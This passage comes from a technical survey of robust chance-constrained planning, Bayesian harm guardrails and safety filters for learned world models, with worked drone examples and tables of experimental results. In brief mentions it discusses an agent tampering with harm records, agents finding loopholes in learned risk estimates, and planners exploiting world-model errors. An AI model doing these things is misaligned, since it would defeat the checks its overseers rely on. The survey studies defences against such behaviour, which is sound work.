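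*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, home and away. One action stays home, and the other leaves with a probability between 25% and 75%. The planner earns 1 for each step at home but must also collect a minimum total from steps away, with a discount factor of 0.5. Frequent departures lower the reward but help meet the constraint, so the reward and the constraint have opposite worst cases.

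Ma and colleagues report a duality gap of 21/22, but they set the required total to 1, which no policy can reach. With a required total of 0.1, their formulas give a best guaranteed reward of 1.727 and a Lagrangian dual value of 1.755, a gap of about 0.027. The gap arises because they consider only policies that follow the same rule at every step. A planner who tosses a weighted coin once, then either always stays or always tries to leave, can guarantee 1.755 and meet the constraint on average over the toss.

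Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, does not use Lagrange multipliers. In each round, it evaluates the policy's worst-case reward and constraints. If a constraint falls short by more than a tolerance, RRPO updates the policy to improve that constraint. Otherwise, it updates the policy to improve the reward. After T rounds, the shortfall in reward and the permitted violation are both of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest total variation distance between any two models in the set. More computation does not remove the second term, so the safety guarantee loosens as the set grows. Ma and colleagues added this term after a reader found an error in the original proof.

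The theorem also assumes that the worst-case evaluations are accurate and that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency, even in the worst case. The second condition is awkward if one state is a crash, although it can be met in a simulator by starting some runs in that state.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) instead uses a penalty designed for separate reward and constraint adversaries. The method's total constraint violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average violation tends to zero. This guarantee does not limit the harm in any single round, and early rounds may be the most dangerous.

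### Certificates for one unknown model

Lu and Yi study a planner that can sample every state and action but does not know the transition distributions. Their method adds the remaining cost budget to the state so a recursion can calculate the probability of exceeding it. It rounds the budget down and each cost up, which can only overstate that probability. At every step, it takes the worst case over the distributions p with KL(P̂‖p) below a limit, including distributions that give probability to next states absent from the data.

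If these sets contain the true distributions, the certificate is valid for every policy in the class at once. Apart from logarithms and constants, the number of samples needed for each state and action is

1/((1 − γ)³ α²) + 1/((1 − γ) ρ²)

Here α is the permitted loss in reward and ρ is a safety margin. The method is compared only with policies whose harm probability is at least ρ below the cap. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve much on this formula in the worst case. Because ρ cannot exceed the cap, a cap of one in a million means the formula gives a sample size of at least a trillion for each state and action.

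The theorem assumes a known limit on how many next states each action can lead to, and a solver that can find a nearly optimal policy among those with valid certificates. Lu and Yi do not claim that such a solver runs in polynomial time.

| Method | What it limits | Models the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interval model checking | Probability of breaking a formal requirement | All within the intervals |
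| Robust shield | Probability of breaking a safety requirement | All in the chosen set |
| RRPO | Expected discounted total | All in the chosen set, with a tolerance that grows with the set |
| Bellman certificates | Probability that discounted cost exceeds a budget | The one true model that produced the samples |
| *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* | Probability of leaving the safe set | The one given model |

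A shield built only from samples, like Lu and Yi's certificate, covers the process that produced those samples. A planner can widen the shield's intervals to allow for later changes, and the shield's safety proof still applies. Lu and Yi's recursion would also remain valid with wider sets, but their sample-size result would not, because it relies on the sets shrinking as data accumulate.

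## Can the set consist of rival world models?

Most of the sets so far start from one model and add distributions near it. A planner may instead have several conflicting theories of how the world works. Suppose three theories fit the drone's records. In the first, only the weather causes gusts. In the second, the wall also deflects the wind and strengthens nearby gusts. In the third, steel in the wall sometimes disturbs the compass, and the drone turns towards the wall. Adjusting the size of the gusts in the first theory cannot produce the third, because the third involves a compass error.

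A set of distributions that represents a belief is called a credal set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) credits the term to Levi and the general theory of such sets to Walley. The paper's definition requires the set to be closed and convex, so it includes every weighted average of its members. The upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any member gives it, so the upper probability of harm is the worst-case harm probability. As with earlier sets, including the averages doesn't change this worst-case probability.

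### A plausibility threshold acts as a radius

Suppose the planner's posterior weights, the probabilities they give the theories after seeing the data, are 90%, 9% and 1%. For a proposed plan, the theories give harm probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5% and 20%. The average is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.335%

This average meets a 1% cap, but the worst case of 20% exceeds it. The average would still meet the cap if the risk under the compass theory were 86%, because a theory with a weight of 1% can add at most one percentage point.

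A planner who takes the worst case over every conceivable theory will never choose to fly, so they need a rule for leaving theories out. The simplest rule is to leave out any theory whose weight is below a set minimum.

| Minimum weight | Theories kept | Worst-case harm probability | 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Weather | 0.1% | Passes |
| 5% | Weather, deflection | 0.5% | Passes |
| 1% | All three | 20% | Fails |

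Lowering the threshold enlarges the set, just as increasing a radius does, but the worst case changes in jumps. It stays at 0.5% as the threshold falls from 9% to just above 1%, then rises to 20% when the threshold reaches 1%.

The threshold also corresponds to a radius. The averaged distribution gives every event at least w times the probability that a theory of weight w gives it, so a KL ball around the average contains that theory once the radius reaches ln(1/w), which is 4.6 for a weight of 1%. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) builds KL balls around such an average. But in this example, a ball of radius 4.6 allows a harm probability of about 87%, compared with 20% when the set is a list of the theories, because the ball also contains many distributions that none of the theories supports.

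### The Bayesian harm bound

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a guardrail, which blocks an action if its estimated risk is too high. The planner starts with a finite or countably infinite list of theories and gives each a prior weight. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that theory assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to total 1. Each theory also assigns a probability of harm to any proposed action.

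The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true theory τ\*. If τ\* is on the list with a positive prior weight, and no two theories make identical predictions, its posterior weight tends to 1. Let w(τ) be a theory's posterior weight and h(τ) its harm probability. The guardrail uses the cautious theory τ̃, the one with the largest product w(τ)h(τ). Once τ\* has the largest weight,

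w(τ\*) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ\*) h(τ\*)

The first step holds because no theory has a larger weight than τ\*, and the second because no theory has a larger product than τ̃. Dividing by w(τ\*) shows that the cautious theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one.

In the drone example, the products are 0.09%, 0.045% and 0.2%, so the compass theory is the cautious one and the guardrail blocks the plan. If the compass theory's weight fell below about 0.45%, the weather theory would become the cautious one and the plan would pass.

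The result does not give the number of observations needed. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by the KL divergence between them. Suppose the deflection theory is true, and only the crash record of this plan can distinguish it from the weather theory. Overcoming the weather theory's 10-to-1 lead would then take about 570 flights on average.

The second result allows dependent data, such as those from a drone that changes its behaviour as it learns. Each theory now describes the whole sequence of observations. The true theory's weight may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far, because the expected value of 1/w(τ\*) never rises. An inequality due to Jean Ville then gives

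P( w(τ\*) ever falls below δ × its prior weight ) ≤ δ

The planner keeps every theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all likelier ones. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set always contains the true theory. This guarantee is a form of coverage, so the worst case over the set bounds the true harm probability of every action. Unlike with the monthly sets in the earlier section, a single δ applies to all updates together.

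If the true theory has a prior weight of 10% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.5%. The compass theory then stays in the set, and the plan fails.

| | Independent data | Dependent data |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | On the list, with positive prior weight | On the list, with a prior weight the planner can bound from below |
| Other theories | Must make different predictions | May make identical predictions |
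| Harm estimate | From the theory with the largest weight × harm | The highest in the set |
| When the bound holds | After some unknown number of observations | At all times, with probability at least 1 − δ |

How the planner divides the theories affects the result. Suppose they replace the compass theory with ten versions, each with a different strength of disturbance and a weight of 0.1%. With α at 0.4%, all ten drop out and the plan passes, although the planner's beliefs have barely changed. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee now requires a lower α because the true version has a smaller prior weight.

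Keeping several theories is especially useful when the data cannot separate them. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts whether harm occurs with one that predicts whether the system records it. The two make the same predictions as long as the recording works. If α is small enough, the set is likely to contain both. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm.

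### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on an agent in a simulated bandit problem, where it repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten features, recorded as zeros and ones, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features earn reward. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have equal prior weight. The reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but if the reward exceeds a set limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends.

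Each guardrail was tested for 10,000 episodes at several risk caps. A guardrail given the true theory had almost no explosions at strict caps but many at a cap of 10% per action. Many are expected at that cap, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each would cause an explosion in 93% of episodes. A guardrail that averaged over the theories had no explosions at strict caps but many at looser ones, and it generally earned less than the one given the true theory.

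The performance of the guardrail for dependent data varied greatly with α. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were low. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem applies only when α is very small. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5%, α must be below about 0.00005.

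At larger values of α, the estimate was still above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low, and the overestimates came from safer actions. An agent that prefers risky actions would therefore get less protection than the overall rate suggests. The true theory was also on the list in every episode, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing.

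### What if the true theory is not on the list?

Realizability is the condition that the true theory is among those considered. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft from 2026, objects that nobody can check this condition independently. To know that the list contains a theory that is right about harm, the planner must already know that their world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against text written with language models, but the logic of the objection is sound. Kosoy's work gives separate reasons to doubt realizability.

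Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of distributions containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world is far more complex than the agent modelling it. Kosoy and Pathak add a difficulty for learners that model each other. Suppose two players each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, so at least one player's assumption can be false.

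Contrary to another of the draft's claims, the bound has a partial approximate fallback when the data are independent. Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence, and *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) proves a similar result for parametric families. The closest theory can still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose every theory on the drone's list is a normal distribution, but the gusts follow the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution from the earlier section, with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior converges to the normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. At a margin of 4.75 metres, that theory understates the risk by a factor of about 1,900, and more data do not correct the error.

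Sometimes the posterior never settles. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the only theories on the list are two equal and opposite biases. If these are 70% heads and 70% tails, an ordinary result such as 55 heads in 100 tosses gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the heads-biased theory. As tossing continues, the odds will eventually reverse, and they will keep reversing.

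### The authors' replies

Bengio and colleagues state the condition openly, and one of their six open problems is to find bounds that need only partial explanations, so that no single theory has to model everything correctly. The other five are:

- limiting excessive caution
- estimating the posterior efficiently
- finding the cautious theory quickly enough to use it before each action
- turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability
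- correcting for errors in a learned risk estimate, including loopholes that the agent might find

A co-author's forum post, also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, agrees that obtaining the posterior and the harm estimates is the hard part. It describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a follow-up by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), explicitly requires realizability. It defends this requirement by allowing theories of any length written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which should cover every known scientific model. But its safety theorem measures harm under the posterior, not the true distribution, and the paper says that the theorem does not settle whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards.

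Such a broad list makes it more plausible that the true theory has positive weight, but the weight may be tiny. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a prior that gives an environment with an n-bit description a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If the true theory needs 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, its weight is roughly 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. With α just below 0.5%, four crash-free test flights would remove the compass theory from the set. The smaller α would raise that number to more than 3,100, even though the compass theory predicts a crash on one flight in five.

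### Theories that leave some things open

A theory is more likely to be true if its claims are weaker. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, each theory assigns every action a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The outcome may follow any distribution in that set, and the distribution may change each time and depend on what has happened before. In one of their examples, a household robot uses fixed probabilities for how objects move but only a set of distributions for how people behave. Realizability then requires only that the constraints of at least one theory on the list hold.

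An agent can learn which constraints hold. Its regret is the reward it could have guaranteed had it known the true theory from the start, minus the reward it earns. For problems with a certain linear structure, Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm whose total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. This guarantee covers average reward but does not limit harm. They also show that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard.

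### A ball around each theory

Another way to relax realizability is to surround each theory with a ball, so that the true distribution only has to be close to one of them. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, develop a version of this for decision-makers who fear that none of their theories is correct. They judge an option by

min over all p of [ expected utility under p + λ × (KL divergence of p from the nearest theory) ]

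The penalty is zero for the theories themselves and grows with distance from them, so implausible distributions count for less. The additional distributions are called a "protective belt". Instead of a radius, the planner has to choose λ, which scales the penalty. A smaller λ means more caution.

Suppose the drone's planner keeps only the weather and deflection theories and puts a KL ball of radius 0.01 around each. Their worst-case harm probabilities rise from 0.1% and 0.5% to about 0.8% and 1.8%, so the plan no longer meets the chance constraint. But these balls don't make up for omitting the compass theory, because the ball around the deflection theory would need a radius of about 0.56 to include that theory's 20% risk. Balls are therefore better suited to small errors in a roughly correct theory, while a different mechanism should be listed as a separate theory.

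The radius must be at least the distance from the true distribution to the nearest theory still in the set. For the heavy-tailed gusts, the KL divergence from the closest normal distribution is about 0.195. A ball of that radius restores coverage, but it raises the margin at a 1% cap to 6.7 metres, while the true distribution requires only 2.6 metres. At a cap of one in a million, the margin is about 620 metres, compared with the 60 metres required.

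With independent data, the posterior helps to choose the centre because it concentrates on the theory that needs the smallest KL radius. It does not show how large that radius must be, because posterior weights only compare theories with each other. A poor theory can have a weight of 99.9% if its rivals are even worse.

Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, note that enlarging the set to compensate for a wrong model makes decisions overly conservative. They instead move the set's centre, using a posterior designed to tolerate misspecification, and measure distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions under two distributions. Their method outperformed other Bayesian and data-based sets on inventory and portfolio problems with misspecified models. Those problems concern costs and returns, so the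 results do not show how well the method would bound the probability of a rare harm.

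## How much safety and performance have experiments measured?

Cherenson and colleagues tested a robust chance constraint on three simulated vehicles. Their filter, DRS-gatekeeper, lets a policy built for speed drive for as long as the filter can certify a safe way out, then switches to a backup policy, such as one that circles away from obstacles.

### A filter that delays the handover

At each step, the filter compares up to 50 candidate times for handing control to the backup policy. For each candidate, it simulates 1,000 runs under the nominal distribution and counts failures using the enlarged threshold for a type-infinity ball. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, corrected for the number of candidates, and picks the latest time whose bound meets the cap. If none does, it keeps the previous handover time.

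In the first test, a vehicle that cannot stop had to reach a goal past two round obstacles. Cherenson and colleagues created the nominal distribution by moving each sample of the true noise by the ball's radius in a random direction, which guaranteed that the ball contained the true distribution. The table shows results from 25 starting points, with a 10% cap and a radius of 0.1.

| Method | Safe runs | Mean time to goal in successful runs |
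|---|---|---|
| Robust control barrier function, which restricts the next action | 16% | 6.15 seconds |
| Wasserstein planner with a linearized vehicle model | 28% | 5.08 seconds |
| Sampling-based shield | 4% | 9.60 seconds |
| Original gatekeeper, which simulates a single run | 16% | 6.51 seconds |
| DRS-gatekeeper | 96% | 7.51 seconds |

The 96% is 24 safe runs out of 25, which is consistent with a true safety rate anywhere from about 80% to 99.9%. For the first two methods, runs where the solver found no feasible action also counted as unsafe, and the published rates don't separate them from collisions. The comparison also lacks a version of DRS-gatekeeper with a radius of zero, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the ball and how much from simulating noise.

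### The price of a lower cap or a larger radius

Cherenson and colleagues also varied the cap and the radius separately, again with 25 runs for each setting.

| Cap | Radius | Safe runs | Mean time to goal | Share of time on backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 96% | never reached | 100% |
| 5% | 0.01 | 88% | 7.49 seconds | 22% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 80% | 7.37 seconds | 26% |
| 50% | 0.01 | 12% | 6.50 seconds | 32% |
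| 5% | 0.01 (second sweep) | 92% | 7.52 seconds | 21% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 96% | 7.53 seconds | 20% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 96% | 7.64 seconds | 21% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 96% | 10.11 seconds | 33% |

The setting with a 5% cap and a radius of 0.01 appears in both sweeps, with 22 safe runs in one and 23 in the other, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.5 made the trip a third longer without any measured gain in safety. But the errors that Cherenson and colleagues added to the nominal distribution scale with the radius, so the runs at the larger radius probably also had a worse model.

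With a 1% cap, the vehicle stayed on its backup policy and never reached the goal because the sample was too small to certify any plan, however safe. The filter reserved half the cap for failures of the backup policy itself, which left about 0.5% for failures before that policy took over. With 50 candidate times and 99% confidence, 1,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.85%. Certifying a plan would have required at least 1,700 failure-free runs for each candidate.

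### Why whole runs can be less safe than the cap

With a 5% cap, 88% of runs were safe in one sweep and 92% in the other, below the 95% that the cap might suggest. Each sweep had only 25 runs at that cap, so bad luck could explain either shortfall. Bad luck cannot explain the result with a 50% cap, where only three of 25 runs were safe. If each run had at least an even chance of being safe, three or fewer safe runs would occur in less than one in 10,000 such experiments.

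This happens because the guarantee applies to each decision separately. A certificate covers one plan, which follows the fast policy until a certain time and then switches to the backup policy. At the next step, the filter can replace that plan with one that switches later, and the full cap applies again regardless of the risk already taken. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this by carrying a limited violation budget from step to step.

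The chance that every certificate is correct also falls as a run gets longer. A 7.5-second run has 150 decisions, and if each certificate had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong certificate would be 78%. Cherenson and colleagues note that the planner can guarantee a whole run by using a smaller cap and a smaller error rate at each step, but this makes it more conservative. Splitting a 5% cap and a 1% error rate equally among 150 decisions would take about 40,000 failure-free simulations per candidate, even with a perfect backup policy.

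Another test checked single decisions by comparing each certified plan with 10,000 long simulations. Each certificate was allowed a 10% chance of being wrong. Across the settings tested, 94% to 100% of the chosen plans met the cap, so the theorem held for the single decisions it covers.

### The racing car and the fighter jet

The other two systems are more realistic, but their guarantee is weaker. It covers only the simulated horizon because nobody verified their backup policies, which Cherenson and colleagues designed by hand. The racing car's backup policy slows it down and follows the centre of the track, and the F-16's makes it climb out of its canyon. The car's simulated horizon is half a second, but braking from racing speed to the backup policy's 6 metres per second takes about two and a half seconds.

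| System (50 trials each) | Safe without the filter | Safe with it | Mean speed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, correct noise model, radius 0 | 92% | 94% | 52.2 and 52.1 m/s |
| Car, wrong noise model, radius 0.25 | 76% | 92% | 52.5 and 51.6 m/s |
| F-16, radius 1 | 40% | 88% | 200 and 194 m/s |

These are large gains for a small loss of speed. The jet also flew about 21 metres higher on average. However, its unfiltered controller followed a path computed from a simplified model without wind, so the 40% is a weak baseline. As with the first vehicle, no test compared the same filter with and without the ball on the same wrong model.

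The wrong model for the car left out errors in measuring the edge of the track, which had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and could reach 2 metres. A type infinity ball of radius 0.25 can't contain errors that large if the track edge is measured in metres, so coverage appears to have failed in the car test with the larger gain. The filter still helped because its threshold counted any simulated run within half a metre of the edge as a failure. That threshold depended on how fast the safety score can change, which the researchers estimated from 100 recorded laps. For the F-16, they fixed this number at 50 for every state.

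### Violations on data the planner has not seen

In power systems, a planner can build the ambiguity set from one year's records and check the plan against a later year. Noori, Tavassoli and Fereidunian (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimization Framework for Electricity Imbalance*, did this for ten electricity users in central Iran who also generate solar power and can trade with each other. The constraint caps the probability that the group runs short of energy. They planned with data from 2019 and tested on 100 samples from 2020 and 2021.

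| Wasserstein radius | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost on later data (dollars) | 557 | 534 | 541 | 587 | 624 |

In Noori and colleagues' plot of the trade-off, violations are more frequent at small radii and fall below 1% at large ones. The largest radius costs about 17% more than the cheapest one. The smallest radius also costs more than the next one up. A plan fitted too closely to the 2019 records is a more likely explanation than the over-conservatism they suggest, because a smaller radius is less conservative. If each test sample counts once, a violation rate below 1% means no violations in 100 samples, which supports a true rate of at most about 3%.

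This study used both the Bonferroni and CVaR approximations, so its plans were stricter than necessary. It also tested the plans against real change over time, since the later years could have fallen outside the ball.

Too much caution can cost far more than 17%. In *Data-Driven Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Dispatch of Multi-Energy Microgrid* (2025), increasing the radius turned an income of $593 on new data into an expense of $440. The study measured only cost, so it does not show how the larger radius affected safety.

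*Contextual Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs* (2026) tests a true Wasserstein chance constraint and reports both cost and violations. It compares a planner that ignores the current conditions with one that uses them. The table gives results for 100 samples, with violation rates under low, central and high conditions.

| Radius | Planner who ignores conditions: cost | Violations | Planner who uses conditions: cost | Violations |
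|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 947 | 1%, 7%, 32% | 818, 897, 1,021 | 12%, 15%, 18% |
| 0.015 | 960 | 1%, 6%, 29% | 887, 997, 1,103 | 4%, 4%, 8% |
| 0.020 | 972 | 1%, 5%, 26% | 970, 1,084, 1,184 | 1%, 1%, 4% |

Doubling the ball's radius raised the first planner's cost only slightly and left its violation rate at 26% under high conditions. The same change cut the second planner's rate from 18% to 4% and raised its cost by 16%. Enlarging the ball was less effective than using a nominal distribution that described the day.

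A good average over datasets can also hide bad individual results. In *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026), plans had to meet a constraint with 90% probability. On 100,000 new draws, they met this target on average once the Wasserstein radius reached 0.3, but the minimized objective rose sharply with the radius. The study also counts how many training datasets led to a plan that met the target, the relevant figure for a planner with only one dataset.

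### Policies trained for changed dynamics

Experiments on reinforcement learning started with limits on expected cost. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, trained agents to balance poles and control simulated walking robots while keeping average cost below a limit. They showed that changing a pole's length or a robot's body could make a trained agent exceed the limit. They then trained robust agents using three altered simulators alongside the normal one. At each step, the agent acted in the normal simulator, but they scored its action by the worst next state among the altered ones.

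The tests used nine or ten alterations that the agents had not seen. The table shows averages over six tasks and two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. Overshoot is how far the average cost exceeds the limit.

| Training | D4PG: reward | D4PG: overshoot | DMPO: reward | DMPO: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint only | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Robust constraint | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
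| Robust reward and constraint | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

The robust agents earned more reward and came closer to meeting the limit, but they did not meet it reliably. In the tasks the paper describes in detail, the limit was 0.1 or 0.115, so exceeding it by 0.10 means reaching about twice the limit. In one walking task, the robust agents stayed well below the limit, and Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been too conservative.

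In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) sought guarantees during training. They argue that the 2020 method finds the worst case for the current policy but then updates the policy with an ordinary algorithm, which may not improve its worst case. Their method, RCPO, first improves the worst-case reward within a small neighbourhood of the current policy, then moves to the nearest policy that meets an approximation of the worst-case constraint. They prove a bound on the constraint violation after each update. The bound shrinks as the step gets smaller, but it also includes any error in finding the worst case.

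Sun and colleagues compared RCPO with a constrained method that doesn't account for model error and a robust method without constraints. They tested three small problems with KL uncertainty sets, in which the policy had to collect at least 2.5, 6 and 0.7 units of a second reward, respectively. RCPO met all three requirements, while the other two methods met only the second. Sun and colleagues also added random noise to the environment in a larger navigation task with a constraint threshold of 0.1. RCPO met the constraint there and collected more reward than two non-robust methods. Ma and colleagues' RRPO followed in 2025.

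### A robust penalty in imitation learning

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, trained a simulated drone to copy an expert that flew a circle of radius 0.8. The safe region ended at 0.8 in two directions, so a perfect copy would touch the boundary. They placed a type-2 Wasserstein ball around each predicted next position and added a penalty to the training loss whenever the worst-case CVaR crossed the boundary.

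The formula is simple because each ball is centred on a single point. With a 5% risk cap split between two boundaries, the drone must aim to stay about 6.3 ball radii inside each one. In the simulations, the ordinary policy entered the unsafe region even without disturbances, and adding an adaptive controller did not prevent this. The new policy departed from the expert's circular path near the boundary and stayed safe. These results are plots of trajectories, with no failure rates.

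This method is only related to a chance constraint, because a penalty lets training give up some safety to imitate more closely. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan also chose the radius by experiment, because the theoretical one depends on the policy still being learned. They did not test an ordinary safety penalty with a fixed margin, which might have worked as well on a circle that touches the boundary.

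### Learned world models

In the experiments so far, people supplied a simulator or data expressed in known quantities. A learned world model instead compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that state will change. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives one example in which a simulated car drives towards a failure region that is missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. A filter trained inside this model learns to treat the dangerous action as safe.

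The UNISafe filter uses several networks trained to predict the next latent state, and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure that the robot must avoid. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that disagreement stays below it on a chosen share of held-out familiar data. The filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one.

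| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Learned filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Variant that also avoids random noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The poor measure of uncertainty in the last row leads to two fewer failures per 100 attempts than UNISafe, but 20 more unfinished attempts. When a real robot playing Jenga replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, it also failed less often with UNISafe than with the filter that ignores uncertainty.

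UNISafe's statistical guarantee limits how often it misclassifies familiar situations as unfamiliar. UNISafe does not cap the probability of harm or use an ambiguity set, and Seo and colleagues warn that the model can still be wrong in situations classified as familiar.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a later method, LUCID, that comes closer to a robust constraint. LUCID puts a KL ball around the model's prediction at each step and uses conformal prediction to set the ball's size. An adversary then searches the ball for the outcome with the highest expected cost. On a real robot arm, failures fell from 44% to 13% when LUCID filtered unsafe actions. In a separate test, the success rate rose from 35% to 70% when LUCID chose among actions proposed by another policy.

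UNISafe avoids unfamiliar states, while LUCID excludes them from the adversary's options because the model often predicts impossible ones. This exclusion keeps the robot from stopping for dangers that don't exist, but it could also hide a real hazard that was missing from the training data. LUCID's adversary also searches by gradient, so it may miss the worst case.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that maintains a set of possible latent states and assumes the least safe one. During operation, the filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image, and widens or narrows the set according to the errors. It can therefore respond to an error only after observing it. Adjusting the set doesn't help if the latent state omits the relevant information, because a filter can distinguish two situations only if the image encoder represents them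 differently, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out.

### How hard did the optimizers search?

A robust constraint matters most when the optimizer is strong enough to find the model's errors and the ambiguity set was not designed to contain the true process. None of these studies tests an actual chance constraint on a learned world model under both conditions.

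| Study | What it limits | Was the true process in the set? | How it searched for plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherenson and colleagues, first vehicle | Worst-case harm probability, per decision | Yes, by construction | Fixed steering rule and up to 50 handover times |
| Cherenson and colleagues, car and F-16 | The same, with unverified backup policies | Apparently not for the car, unknown for the F-16 | Sampling planner for the car, path tracker for the F-16 |
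| Noori and colleagues | CVaR approximation of harm probability | Not guaranteed, tested on later years | Convex optimization |
| *Contextual Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs* | Worst-case harm probability | Not guaranteed | Exact optimization |
| Mankowitz and colleagues | Worst-case expected cost | Not guaranteed, tested on unseen simulators | Deep reinforcement learning |
| Sun and colleagues | Worst-case expected total | Yes in the small problems, not guaranteed in navigation | Reinforcement learning in small steps |
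| Aboudonia and Hovakimyan | Penalty on worst-case CVaR | Not guaranteed | Training on an expert's flights |
| Seo and colleagues | Predicted failure and model disagreement | No ambiguity set | Reinforcement learning inside the learned model |
| Seo and Bajcsy | Worst-case expected cost | Calibrated on held-out data | Reinforcement learning and action selection inside the learned model |

The power-system solver searches thoroughly, but its plans cannot change the weather, so it can exploit only errors in the records. Mankowitz and colleagues' agents could exploit errors in the model of how the robots move, but the researchers altered only a few physical quantities of their choosing.

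The block task gives the clearest sign of a filter exploiting the world model's errors. The filter that ignored uncertainty had learned its backup actions inside the world model, and some were unfamiliar ones that the model wrongly predicted to be safe. With UNISafe, the model's average error along the robot's path fell from 60 to 43, because the robot stayed closer to situations in the model's training data.

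## What can an optimizer still exploit?

A plan can satisfy a correctly computed robust constraint and still exceed the cap on the probability of the harm event if the true process lies outside the ambiguity set. It can also cause harm that the definition of the harm event doesn't cover.

### Hazards missing from the model

An ambiguity set cannot raise the probability of a hazard that the model has no variable for, such as the aircraft missing from the drone's model.

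In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the taxi stopped with the pedestrian underneath it. Its software had lost track of her and misclassified the collision as a side impact, so a twentieth of a second later the taxi began to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. It dragged her about 20 feet, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

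Suppose Cruise had put an ambiguity set around the taxi's predictions. If those predictions had no state for a person under the car, every distribution in the set would have given zero probability to dragging her, and pulling over would have satisfied the chance constraint at any radius. The taxi was following its normal procedure, and Koopman's account contains no evidence that an optimizer had searched for this gap in the model, although Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite the crash as a case of model exploitation.

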